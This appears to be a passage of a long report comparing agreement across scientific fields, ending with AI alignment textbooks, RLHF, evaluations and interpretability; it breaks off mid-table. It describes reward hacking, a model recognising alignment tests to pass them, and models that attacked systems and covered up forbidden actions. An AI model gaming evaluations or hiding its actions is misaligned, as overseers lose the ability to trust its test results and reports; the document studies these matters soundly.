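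| Expected from random error | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Medical results agreed about as well as those in physics, relative to their stated errors. But physicists often had smaller errors as a share of the quantity measured, and they reduced them faster. Errors in nuclear and particle physics halved roughly every 15 years. A new measurement in nuclear physics was typically twice as precise as the best earlier one, while a new medical study was typically less precise than the best earlier one. Physicists can therefore often wait for a better experiment to settle a dispute.

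Shrinking errors are a better sign of progress than a low Birge ratio, but they depend partly on cost. Halving the statistical error of a medical trial takes about four times as many patients, however well doctors agree on their methods.

Some of the agreement in physics may come from what physicists expect to find. Bailey found that physics measurements agreed more closely when published around the same time, which suggests that physicists share methods or recheck surprising results more carefully than expected ones. In the comparisons between laboratories, nobody knew the expected value or the other laboratories' results, and large disagreements were much more common. But these comparisons included many difficult chemical analyses, such as measuring mercury in salmon, so expectations may explain only part of the difference.

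Bailey also applied his method to a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies. In 31% of the 87 pairs he could use, the original and repeat results differed by more than twice their combined error, nearly twice the rate in particle physics. Psychology did worse here than in Hedges's comparison, probably in part because journals had selected the original results for being positive.

### Recent replication projects

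In the largest recent replication project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 and covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Reviewers checked each replication plan in advance. Some teams collected new data, while others used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed.

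The replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims. When each paper was weighted equally, the rate was 49.3%. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Some of the failures may be real but small effects. Half of the replications had a sample of 545 or more. A study of that size will almost always detect a correlation of 0.25, but will detect one of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the data and found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to reach a verdict. Correcting for bias in the original studies brought the combined estimates much closer to the replication results, but they still indicated some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method.

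The replication rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A replication rate is hard to interpret, or to compare with the rate in another field, unless the researchers say which definition they used.

The replication rate, judged by the usual test of statistical significance, ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. But the sample included only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers, and chance could easily have produced the differences between the six disciplines. The sample also depended on which studies volunteers had the skills and money to repeat.

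Biology experiments replicated no better in a large Brazilian project. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative recruited 56 laboratories to repeat experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of cell activity, a measure of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The laboratories completed 143 replications of 56 experiments, and a committee that had not seen the results accepted 90 replications of 45 experiments as valid.

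Between 20% and 44% of these experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The lowest figure is for statistical significance in the original direction, and it rises to 26% among experiments with adequate statistical power. Both figures are well below the rate of about half in the social sciences, contrary to what the hierarchy of the sciences would predict. But the sample covers inexpensive experiments from one country, so it is a poor guide to biology as a whole.

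Several laboratories repeated most of the experiments, so the Initiative could also compare the replications with one another. They tended to be closer to each other than to the original result, so ordinary variation between laboratories cannot explain all the failures to replicate. Before the work began, 70 researchers predicted which results would replicate, and their predictions were moderately accurate. Scientists may therefore doubt some published results that nobody has publicly challenged.

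Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 replication projects, mostly in psychology and the social sciences. They found no overall improvement over time and no robust link between a project's field and its replication rate. Their sample did not include physics, so it cannot show whether replication rates are lower in the social sciences than in the physical sciences.

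### Many analysts and the same data

Researchers can also reach different results from the same data. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 457 analysts carried out 504 new analyses of data from 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently tested one claim from each study, using the methods they thought best.

The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses, found no effect or could not decide in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Their estimates of the size of the effects matched the original less often. Only 34% were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate, and 57% were within 0.20.

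All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. If every claim had the same 74% chance of being supported by each analyst, all five analysts would support it only 22% of the time. Some claims must therefore be much more robust than others. In experiments, 44% of estimates were close to the original, compared with 28% in observational studies. Analysts of observational data have to make some choices that are already settled by the design of an experiment, such as which other influences to adjust for. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original result, so incompetence probably doesn't explain most of the differences.

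Even repeating the original analysis can be difficult. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on an attempt to reproduce 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles from the authors' final datasets, but only 28% from the raw data. Much of the difficulty was in reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by sharing their data and code, even if they don't agree on any theory.

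### Agreement among results and among researchers

Researchers can agree on a result that later experiments do not reproduce. In 1961 a standard reference work, *The Metals Handbook*, gave figures for how well 64 elements conduct heat. Hedges reports that by 1975 physicists knew 25 of these figures were wrong by more than 10%, and one by 245%. Until somebody repeated the measurements, engineers who used the handbook would have agreed on these wrong figures.

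Theorists can also disagree about results that repeat. Physicists can reliably produce high-temperature superconductivity, for example, but still dispute its cause. Replication cannot settle such a dispute if every theory predicts the same result. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication may share a design flaw, so that the effect repeats and researchers misinterpret it both times.

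Measurements of the strength of gravity are notoriously inconsistent, yet few physicists doubt the theory of gravity because of this. Hedges observed that when physics experiments conflict, physicists usually look for a fault in somebody's method, and only a long series of failures would make them reconsider the theory. He thought that theories in the social sciences seldom provided this stability. The same amount of disagreement between two experiments can therefore lead researchers in one field to check their equipment and those in another to reopen basic questions.

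## Surveys of what researchers in established fields believe

The most direct way to find out whether researchers agree is to ask them, either how united their field is or what they themselves believe. The two approaches can give quite different answers about how much they agree.

### How much agreement researchers perceive

In 1972 the sociologists Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon published a much-cited survey of faculty and department chairs in 20 departments in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (Pfeffer, 1993) reports that they asked respondents to rank these four fields, plus biology, economics and psychology, by how much researchers in each field agreed on laws, theory and methods. Evans and colleagues note that both physicists and sociologists ranked physics and chemistry highest and sociology and political science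 lowest.

The ranking may show little more than reputation, since few physicists know what sociologists argue about but most have heard that sociology is a soft science. The answers to Lodahl and Gordon's questions about teaching are better evidence, because professors who plan courses together find out whether they agree. Social scientists reported less agreement than physical scientists about course content and the requirements for graduate degrees.

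Pfeffer acknowledged that such surveys may measure perceived rather than actual agreement. Other researchers therefore looked at what departments did, including how long their chains of prerequisite courses were. Teachers can build a long chain only if they agree on what students should learn first. A scale that combined chain length with the length of dissertations and their abstracts correlated above 0.8 with Lodahl and Gordon's results. But with only seven fields, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.97.

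Philosophers have compared perceived and actual agreement more directly. In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed philosophers' views and at the same time asked 727 people, most of them professional philosophers or PhDs, to predict the results. Their predictions were often far off. If philosophers misjudge opinion in their own field, physicists' opinions about sociology deserve little weight.

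People also differ over whether agreement is desirable. *An internal review of a discipline* (Houghton, 1983) surveyed the editors of eleven speech communication journals, all of whom replied. They thought their field had paradigms but did not regard a paradigm as a sign of maturity, and they worried that developing the paradigms further would leave less room for a variety of approaches.

### Economists on policy

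Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, studied what economists believe about particular claims. They used a panel of distinguished economists chosen by the University of Chicago's business school, with equal numbers from the top seven departments. From September 2011, the panel regularly received statements about current economic questions, and members could agree, disagree or say they were uncertain. Gordon and Dahl analysed 2,834 answers to 80 statements, which is about 86% of the possible answers if all 41 members received every statement.

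Only 6% of the answers contradicted the majority of economists with an opinion, by disagreeing when most agreed or agreeing when most disagreed. But about 30% differed from the most common answer when Gordon and Dahl counted "uncertain" as a separate position. One statement was that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise economic growth by at least one percentage point in 2012. Of the panel, 54% disagreed, 41% were uncertain and nobody agreed. This is a consensus unless "uncertain" counts as a separate position, in which case the panel was divided.

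Economists agreed more when there was a large academic literature on the question. On these questions, the share of uncertain answers was about 25 percentage points lower than on questions with no literature, and the share that rejected the consensus was about 8 points lower. Economists disagreed most over whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports, which had been little researched at the time. This fits the view that researchers in a field disagree mainly because they have not had time to gather evidence. But Gordon and Dahl compared different questions and did not follow the same question over time. Economists may also write more about questions that their data can answer. Gordon and Dahl used their own judgement to classify each literature as large or small.

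They found no sign of rival schools of thought. Economists from the same department or doctoral programme were no more likely to agree than other economists. Two economists who had worked in Washington for opposing parties were no more likely to disagree than any other pair.

*An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that 41 selected economists do not represent the profession. It cites a survey of economics professors in which only 49.3% opposed raising the minimum wage, and Democratic and Republican voters often gave quite different answers. Since both the respondents and the questions were different, the survey cannot show whether the panel was unusual or its questions were easier. Whether to raise the minimum wage is also partly a matter of values. Two economists can agree on how many jobs an increase would eliminate but disagree about whether higher pay for other workers is worth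 it.

### Philosophers on philosophy

A much larger survey of philosophers followed in 2020. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, up from 30 in 2009. About 23% of the 7,685 people invited replied.

Many of the questions offered a choice between rival positions. PhilPapers (2020) listed examples in advance, including whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective and whether abstract objects such as numbers exist. On free will, about 59% accepted or leaned towards the view that it is compatible with determinism, 19% thought that people have free will and that determinism is false, and 11% thought there is no free will. About 52% favoured a physical account of the mind, and 32% rejected one. A larger share, roughly 80%, accepted that there is an external world that we can know about.

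The organisers wanted to know where philosophers stood on the classic disputes. They had little reason to ask questions that every competent philosopher would answer the same way, such as whether a particular argument is logically valid. These figures may therefore make the field look more divided than it is.

### Physicists on quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is a more revealing case because physicists agree about so much of it. An object's state is described by a wavefunction, a mathematical expression that gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Before a measurement, an electron's wavefunction may be spread over many places, but a detector finds the electron in only one. Physicists all calculate the probabilities in the same way, and experiments have confirmed them extremely well, but physicists have disagreed for a century about what the electron is doing before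 anyone detects it.

In 2025, *Nature* surveyed physicists on how they interpret quantum mechanics. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, the journal emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and also invited people attending a centenary meeting. It received more than 1,100 replies, a response rate of about 7%.

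| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Which interpretation is best? | Copenhagen 36%; interpretations based on information or knowledge 17%; many worlds 15%; Bohmian mechanics 7%; spontaneous collapse 4% |
| What is the wavefunction? | A useful tool 47%; something real 36%; a description of subjective beliefs 8% |
| Is there a boundary between quantum and classical objects? | Yes 45%; no 45%; not sure 10% |
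| Does an unobserved electron pass through both of two slits? | Yes 31%; no 14%; the question is meaningless 48% |

In the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, an electron has no definite position until someone measures it. Supporters of many worlds believe that every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of reality. In Bohmian mechanics, the electron always has a definite position, and a wave guides its path. According to spontaneous collapse theories, wavefunctions occasionally shrink to a definite state without a measurement.

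Even physicists who chose the same interpretation of quantum mechanics often meant different things by it. Of those who favoured Copenhagen, 29% said the wavefunction was real and 63% said it was only information about possible results. Only 24% of all respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, and the rest considered it merely adequate or useful in some circumstances.

The exact percentages are doubtful because so few researchers replied. Those who care about interpretation may have been more likely to answer, and only 20% of respondents who had worked on philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory chose Copenhagen. If that group is overrepresented, true support for Copenhagen is higher than 36%. But the disagreement is too wide for this bias alone to explain. It is also unlikely to disappear as older physicists retire, since *The measurement problem, measured* (CERN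 Courier, 2025) reports a diversity of views in every generation.

### Which kind of agreement maturity requires

Physicists disagree about what exists according to quantum mechanics, one of the most successful areas of physics. The field would therefore fail a test of maturity that required such agreement, though it would easily pass one that required only shared results and methods on which new work builds. Two engineers who disagree about whether parallel worlds exist can build a quantum computer together because they calculate its behaviour in the same way. "We wouldn’t have a quantum computer if everyone was like me," Renato Renner, a physicist who works on the foundations of quantum mechanics, told *Nature*.

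Disagreements about electricity before Franklin did more harm than disagreements about how to interpret quantum mechanics, because researchers' beliefs about what electricity was affected which experiments they did and which results they tried to explain. Most physicists can use one another's results without settling how to interpret quantum mechanics. Disagreement is therefore a better sign of immaturity when it stops researchers from building on one another's work. Comte's quarrel with introspective psychology was a disagreement of this kind, since anyone who rejected introspection also had to reject the findings based on it.

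Questions about how to interpret quantum mechanics can become questions that experiments help answer. In the 1960s John Bell showed that some views about reality had testable consequences. Measurements on entangled particles, whose states remain linked when they are far apart, later ruled out any theory in which particles have definite properties before measurement and only their immediate surroundings can influence them. Spontaneous collapse theories change the equation that governs the wavefunction, so experiments might rule them out too. In the *Nature* survey, 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the interpretations.

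Physicists may also need to settle some of these questions to make further progress. Quantum mechanics does not describe gravity, and three-quarters of the respondents expected a more complete theory to replace it. Agreement about calculations is enough for building quantum computers, but finding that theory may require more. The theoretical physicist Carlton Caves called the lack of an agreed account of reality embarrassing, while the philosopher Elise Crull thought the debate was producing progress and creativity.

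### Vickers's 95% threshold

Surveys could also identify which individual claims are secure. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposed that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. In a separate article, he added that these scientists must be willing to state the claim without caveats or hedging. He thought a community would reach this level of agreement only when it had far more evidence than any one person could assess.

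*Second level evidence for future-proof science* describes a difficulty with judging theories directly by their success. A correct prediction suggests that a theory is at least partly true, but scientists may learn which parts were unnecessary only when later research refutes them. Vickers avoids this problem by looking at what scientists believe instead of the evidence itself.

Vickers chooses his claims carefully. The examples in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, his reply to three reviewers of his book, include the claims that smoking causes cancer and that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. Researchers could change their minds about how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does. Leaving out the mechanism makes the claim safer but also less informative. A field could have many such facts and still lack a theory that explains them.

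Classical physics is a problem for the proposal, since nineteenth-century physicists were confident of theories that their successors replaced. Vickers replies that their community was not diverse enough to count, because it consisted almost entirely of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He also doubts that a more diverse community would have called the same claims established facts. But if few scientific communities before the twentieth century were diverse enough, most claims that meet his conditions have had only decades in which to be overturned. His statement that none ever has been then gives the proposal less support than it seems to.

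The reviewers raised other objections. Nicola Mößner asked when exactly a community is diverse enough. Vickers answered that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so he can set the standard high and accept that many true claims will not meet it. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín asked what practical difference it makes to be certain rather than fairly sure. Vickers gave the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors have to decide whether to label a statement "very high confidence" or present it as fact without a label.

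It is also hard to measure whether agreement reaches a threshold as high as 95%. Suppose 23% of scientists answer a survey, as in the 2020 survey of philosophers, and 97% of them accept a claim. If 94% of those who did not answer also accept it, the true figure is 94.7%, so a three-point difference between the two groups is enough to put the claim below the threshold. Vickers suggests checking whether experts still debate the claim at their conferences, which is a rougher test but does not depend on who answers a survey.

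### How the choice of questions sets the result

At a philosophy of science conference in 2023, Vickers asked his audience whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Over 95% agreed. This result alone would make philosophers look unusually united, even though they are divided about free will.

Cancer research would also look settled or divided depending on what a survey asked. Researchers agree that smoking causes cancer, but, as de Melo-Martín pointed out, they still debate how to define cancer and classify its types.

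The mix of questions in a survey can greatly change the average agreement. In a field where 97% of researchers accept each settled claim and the most popular answer to each disputed question gets 40%, the average is 91% if nine out of ten questions concern settled claims. If only one in ten does, the same opinions produce an average of 46%.

Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. Coda Story describes an early trial in which Vickers asked colleagues about the colour of grass. Some answered that colour is an objective property of grass, while others argued that only light of certain wavelengths exists and that green is how people perceive it. The answers were nearly worthless as a measure of agreement because people had taken a simple question as a philosophical one. Gordon and Dahl's panel had less trouble with this because its members usually saw draft statements in advance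 and could suggest clearer wording.

A fair comparison between fields would draw questions at random from each field's textbooks and, separately, from its recent papers. Answers to the textbook questions would show how firmly researchers hold the field's basic claims, and answers to the rest would show how much they disagree about newer work. In a young field such as AI alignment, it would be difficult to find enough textbook claims to ask about.

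## Textbooks, courses and standard methods in AI alignment

AI alignment had textbooks by late 2026, although all of them were new. The broadest was Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which CRC Press published in 2025. Alignment had been an organised field for about ten years by then, close to the twelve years that molecular biologists waited for Watson's book. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted to bring together knowledge scattered across several disciplines, but he warned in the introduction that the research was too new and changed too fast for a definitive guide. He also offers the text free online, with a course based on it.

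The *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) has nine online chapters, on topics from what AI systems can do to how researchers study their inner workings. Its publisher, the French centre CeSIA, also supplies materials for teaching from it. According to the project's page on Manifund, a funding site, newcomers without the *Atlas* spend hours piecing together the same ideas.

The newest books are narrower. *A Practical Guide to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (March 2026) and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (in print July 2026) both teach a single technique, training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. AI companies use this technique in their products, and Lambert wants to give readers the skills to get jobs. These books may therefore reflect the job market more than agreement among researchers.

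Students can also start with *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey for beginners that *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2026. Some universities teach the subject within broader courses. Stanford's 2026 course on trust and safety included a lecture, *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), on misuse, regulation and how AI companies build safety into their models.

### Four contents pages compared

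A small comparison of Hendrycks's textbook, the Atlas, the survey by Ji and colleagues, and Lambert's book gives some idea of how much they have in common. It uses nine broad topics that at least two of these works discuss. A topic counts as covered if it appears, under any name, in a work's table of contents, abstract or introduction. For the Atlas, the comparison uses the chapter summaries instead.

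| Topic | Hendrycks | Atlas | Ji and colleagues | Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that exploit a flawed measure of success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception by AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
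| Governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goals that go wrong outside training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervising AI on tasks people cannot easily judge | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only two topics appear in all four works, but six appear in all three of the general ones. A "no" means the topic is missing from the headings and opening pages, though the book may still discuss it elsewhere. Some of the judgments are debatable. Another reader might count Hendrycks's section on emergent goals as coverage of goals that go wrong, or Lambert's pages on persona vectors (patterns of internal activity linked to traits such as malice) as interpretability.

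The overlap is weak evidence of shared concepts, because broad topics overlap much more easily than terms do, as in the sociology textbooks.

Counting terms would also exaggerate the differences here. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up, so it empties the bin and picks the rubbish up again. Hendrycks calls this proxy gaming, Ji and colleagues call it reward hacking, and Lambert discusses it under over-optimization. Grey and colleagues treat reward hacking as one form of specification gaming. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the mechanism that gives out the reward. Grey and colleagues list this alongside reward hacking, while Ji and colleagues regard it as a special case of reward hacking.

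The works differ more over what "alignment" means. Ji and colleagues define it as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and they include robustness and interpretability among its four objectives. Hendrycks covers monitoring and robustness in separate sections from alignment, and his alignment section is mostly about deception and power. Researchers who agree on the facts about a project could therefore still disagree about whether it is alignment research.

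Some vocabulary has begun to spread. Ji and colleagues divide the field into forward alignment (training systems to be aligned) and backward alignment (checking and governing them afterwards). *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) adopts these terms and adds another distinction, while noting that forward and backward alignment blur when a system keeps learning after release.

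### Whether students can solve set problems

If Kuhn was right about exemplars, a textbook's exercises are a better sign of a shared base than its list of topics. Lambert's book comes closest to what he described. Six of its 17 chapters include suggested experiments, and Lambert supplies code for the algorithms. One chapter explains how to train a reward model, a program that scores answers so as to predict which of two a person will prefer. If answers A and B have the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is:

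P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 0.73. The penalty for a prediction is −log P, where P is the probability given to the choice the person actually made, so it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scores to make this penalty as small as possible over many real choices. A student can check this calculation and then run it on real data. But a correct calculation does not show that the people chose well, or that a model trained on their choices will do what its users intend.

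Hendrycks provides quizzes and discussion questions on the textbook's website, and parts of the book suit problems with definite answers. One section covers "nines of reliability", a way of describing systems that work 99% or 99.9% of the time. A student could calculate that a system with 99.9% reliability has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent uses without a failure. Hendrycks deliberately chose "time-tested" frameworks like this one, which comes from safety engineering, and the prisoner's dilemma, which comes from game theory and is treated at length. The section headed "Alignment" is about 19 pages long, compared with 84 for the chapter on collective action.

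Alignment researchers can inherit part of their shared base this way, as biochemists did. However, solving the borrowed problems does not teach anyone how to align an AI system, and the Atlas's chapter summaries do not list that among the skills readers will gain. The skills they list are evaluating claims, joining discussions and understanding the existing strategies.

Many of the field's standard examples describe failures. Ji and colleagues describe an AI system that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the system often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Students learn to recognise a problem from this example, whereas Huygens found a solution he could copy in Galileo's rolling ball.

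### How quickly the material dates

Alignment researchers complain that their textbooks go out of date within a year. Lambert publishes a log of changes to his book, which allows a rough check of this complaint. He started the book in May 2024, finished a first version in April 2025, added a chapter on the use of software tools that July and reorganised the chapters the following January. In April 2026 he told readers to expect fewer changes because the book was going to print.

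Lambert's online edition of 12 August 2026 described three standard training recipes, the oldest from 2022. By 11 September, about two months after the printed book came out, the online edition had a new section on the transition to a newer recipe and to AI agents. But the topics of Lambert's first chapters in 2024, including reward models and preferences, still had their own chapters two years later. The complaint therefore applies more to the recipes than to the ideas behind them.

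The references are also recent. In the opening pages of their February 2024 version, Ji and colleagues cite about 80 works, roughly four-fifths of them from 2019 or later. Rapid growth alone could explain that share, as it can explain a high score on Price's index.

### Training on feedback

Training on feedback has a largely standard procedure. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions by showing it examples. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a variant called Constitutional AI, another AI model judges the answers by a written set of principles. Researchers who follow the same procedure may still measure its success differently, or doubt that it addresses the main problem.

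The details are less settled. Lambert says that best practices for training reward models are not firmly established and depend on the application. In the welcome to *The RLHF Book*, an early edition of his book, he says he is constantly shocked by how little information is public, even on the definitions of common training algorithms. Researchers outside the leading companies can't follow or criticise unpublished procedures.

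The measure of success is a bigger difficulty. A reward score only approximates what people want, and a model that pursues it too hard may find answers that score well and serve users badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

Adjusted reward = r − λD

In the formula r − λD, r is the reward, D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of its starting version, and λ is a number the developers choose. If one version of a model has a reward of 5 and a drift of 20, and a more cautious version has a reward of 4 and a drift of 5, the choice of λ decides which scores higher. With λ at 0.1, the cautious version scores 3.5 and the other scores 3. With λ at 0.05, the cautious version scores 3.75 and the other scores 4. The formula can't determine which version people would be happier with, so developers have to test both.

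Several researchers doubt that the method addresses the main problem. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, call it a superficial fix because developers apply it after a model has already acquired most of its skills and reasoning patterns. They quote Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, who called it "obviously inadequate for aligning really powerful models". They propose building values into the training text from the start, but they present this as an idea to consider and report no test of it. Ji and colleagues point out that human judges have biases and struggle to evaluate complex work. Lambert is more favourable and considers the method crucial for shaping the style and behaviour of models, but not a solution to every problem.

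Engineers can build on one another's work despite these doubts, as quantum physicists do despite theirs. But a high reward score predicts a model's behavior much less reliably than a quantum calculation predicts the result of an experiment.

### Behavioural evaluations

In a behavioural evaluation, researchers put a model in a chosen situation and record what it does. Grey and colleagues distinguish tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can copy itself to other computers, from tests of what it tends to do by default. They also describe control evaluations, which check whether safeguards would hold if the model worked against them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) opens its risk assessment section with evaluations of AI systems. Its contributors evidently think such tests matter and still need much research.

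Alignment test scores can become misleading as models improve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute the drop to the model having become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

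Suppose a model misbehaves 8% of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers will record a rate of 4%, and if it recognises all of them, they will record 0%. A falling score could mean that the model's behaviour has improved or that it has become better at recognising tests. The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 is uncertain too, since the correction was partial and altering a model's internal activity might change its behaviour in other ways.

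Researchers share the general procedure, but they cannot assume that a test measures the same thing in two successive models. Evaluations also only detect misalignment, so even a perfect test would be only part of the answer for someone who thinks the main problem is how to correct it.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A 2021 paper, quoted by the blogger testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compared this with turning a finished program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared list of unsolved problems for the field, written by researchers from more than a dozen companies, universities and other organisations.

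Researchers have had no shared way to tell when a puzzle is solved. A popular tool of the early 2020s was the sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to separate a model's activity into distinct concepts. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that a language model with one of these networks inserted usually performed like a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Another researcher wanted to judge the tool partly by how well people could explain the concepts it found. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that researchers did not know how to evaluate its quality.

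Researchers even dispute the reason for using sparse autoencoders. Early researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, an idea called superposition. Nick Cammarata, who helped produce the original evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that he and his colleagues had misread it. He now thinks researchers can study neurons directly, and calls for "rapid normal science" on them.

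In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons. In preliminary work on a newer model, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of the neural responses had one main job. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tools were different. Cammarata also acknowledges that the newer figure depends on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job.

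Some of the field's tools do improve as Collins described, with researchers modifying one instrument to make the next. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. Other researchers soon improved it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined that improvement with their own to make the J++ lens, which can directly replace the original and did better on their tests. They released their code, but asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than as a mature paper.

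### A change of aim

Two leading teams have moved away from the goal of explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", working directly on safety problems and testing progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging methods by their performance on proxy tasks, measurable tasks clearly connected to a safety goal. He noted that a simple way of altering activations had worked better on Sonnet 4.5 than more complex methods. A month later, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) complained that interpretability methods rarely connect understanding to action.

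Anthropic's team described a similar change a year after DeepMind's. Its long-term aim had been to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and present-day needs had become more pressing. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which made bad behaviour harder to catch by reading their output.

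One of the team's newer tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it. Lindsey says that such tools now help monitor Anthropic's deployed models, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

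This change of aim could be a sign of immaturity or progress. A team giving up its central goal without agreeing on how to measure success suggests an unsettled field. But choosing solvable problems is part of Kuhn's normal science. It is easier to tell whether a tool has exposed a misaligned model than whether somebody has fully understood a network. Lindsey's reasons are partly of this kind and partly about urgency.

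The two teams also work for companies that need to release safe products, so their similar decisions may reflect similar pressures. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, concluded nearly the opposite in the same year. He thinks the prospects for understanding networks from the inside may be far better than researchers had feared.

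## How far alignment researchers agree, and why they do not

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover a representative sample of alignment researchers. The two most useful surveys each had fewer than 60 respondents, and the answers depended heavily on whom the organisers invited.

### Research priorities

The most detailed figures come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 technical research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated each area's importance from 1 to 5, according to whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also rated each area's tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring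 significant progress.

| Research area | Ratings of importance | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 0.38 |
| Methods and metrics for evaluations | 14 | 4.14 | 0.44 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 0.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 8 | 4.38 | 0.55 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 8 | 3.38 | 2.55 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 2.63 |
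| Feature and circuit analysis | 7 | 3.43 | 2.95 |

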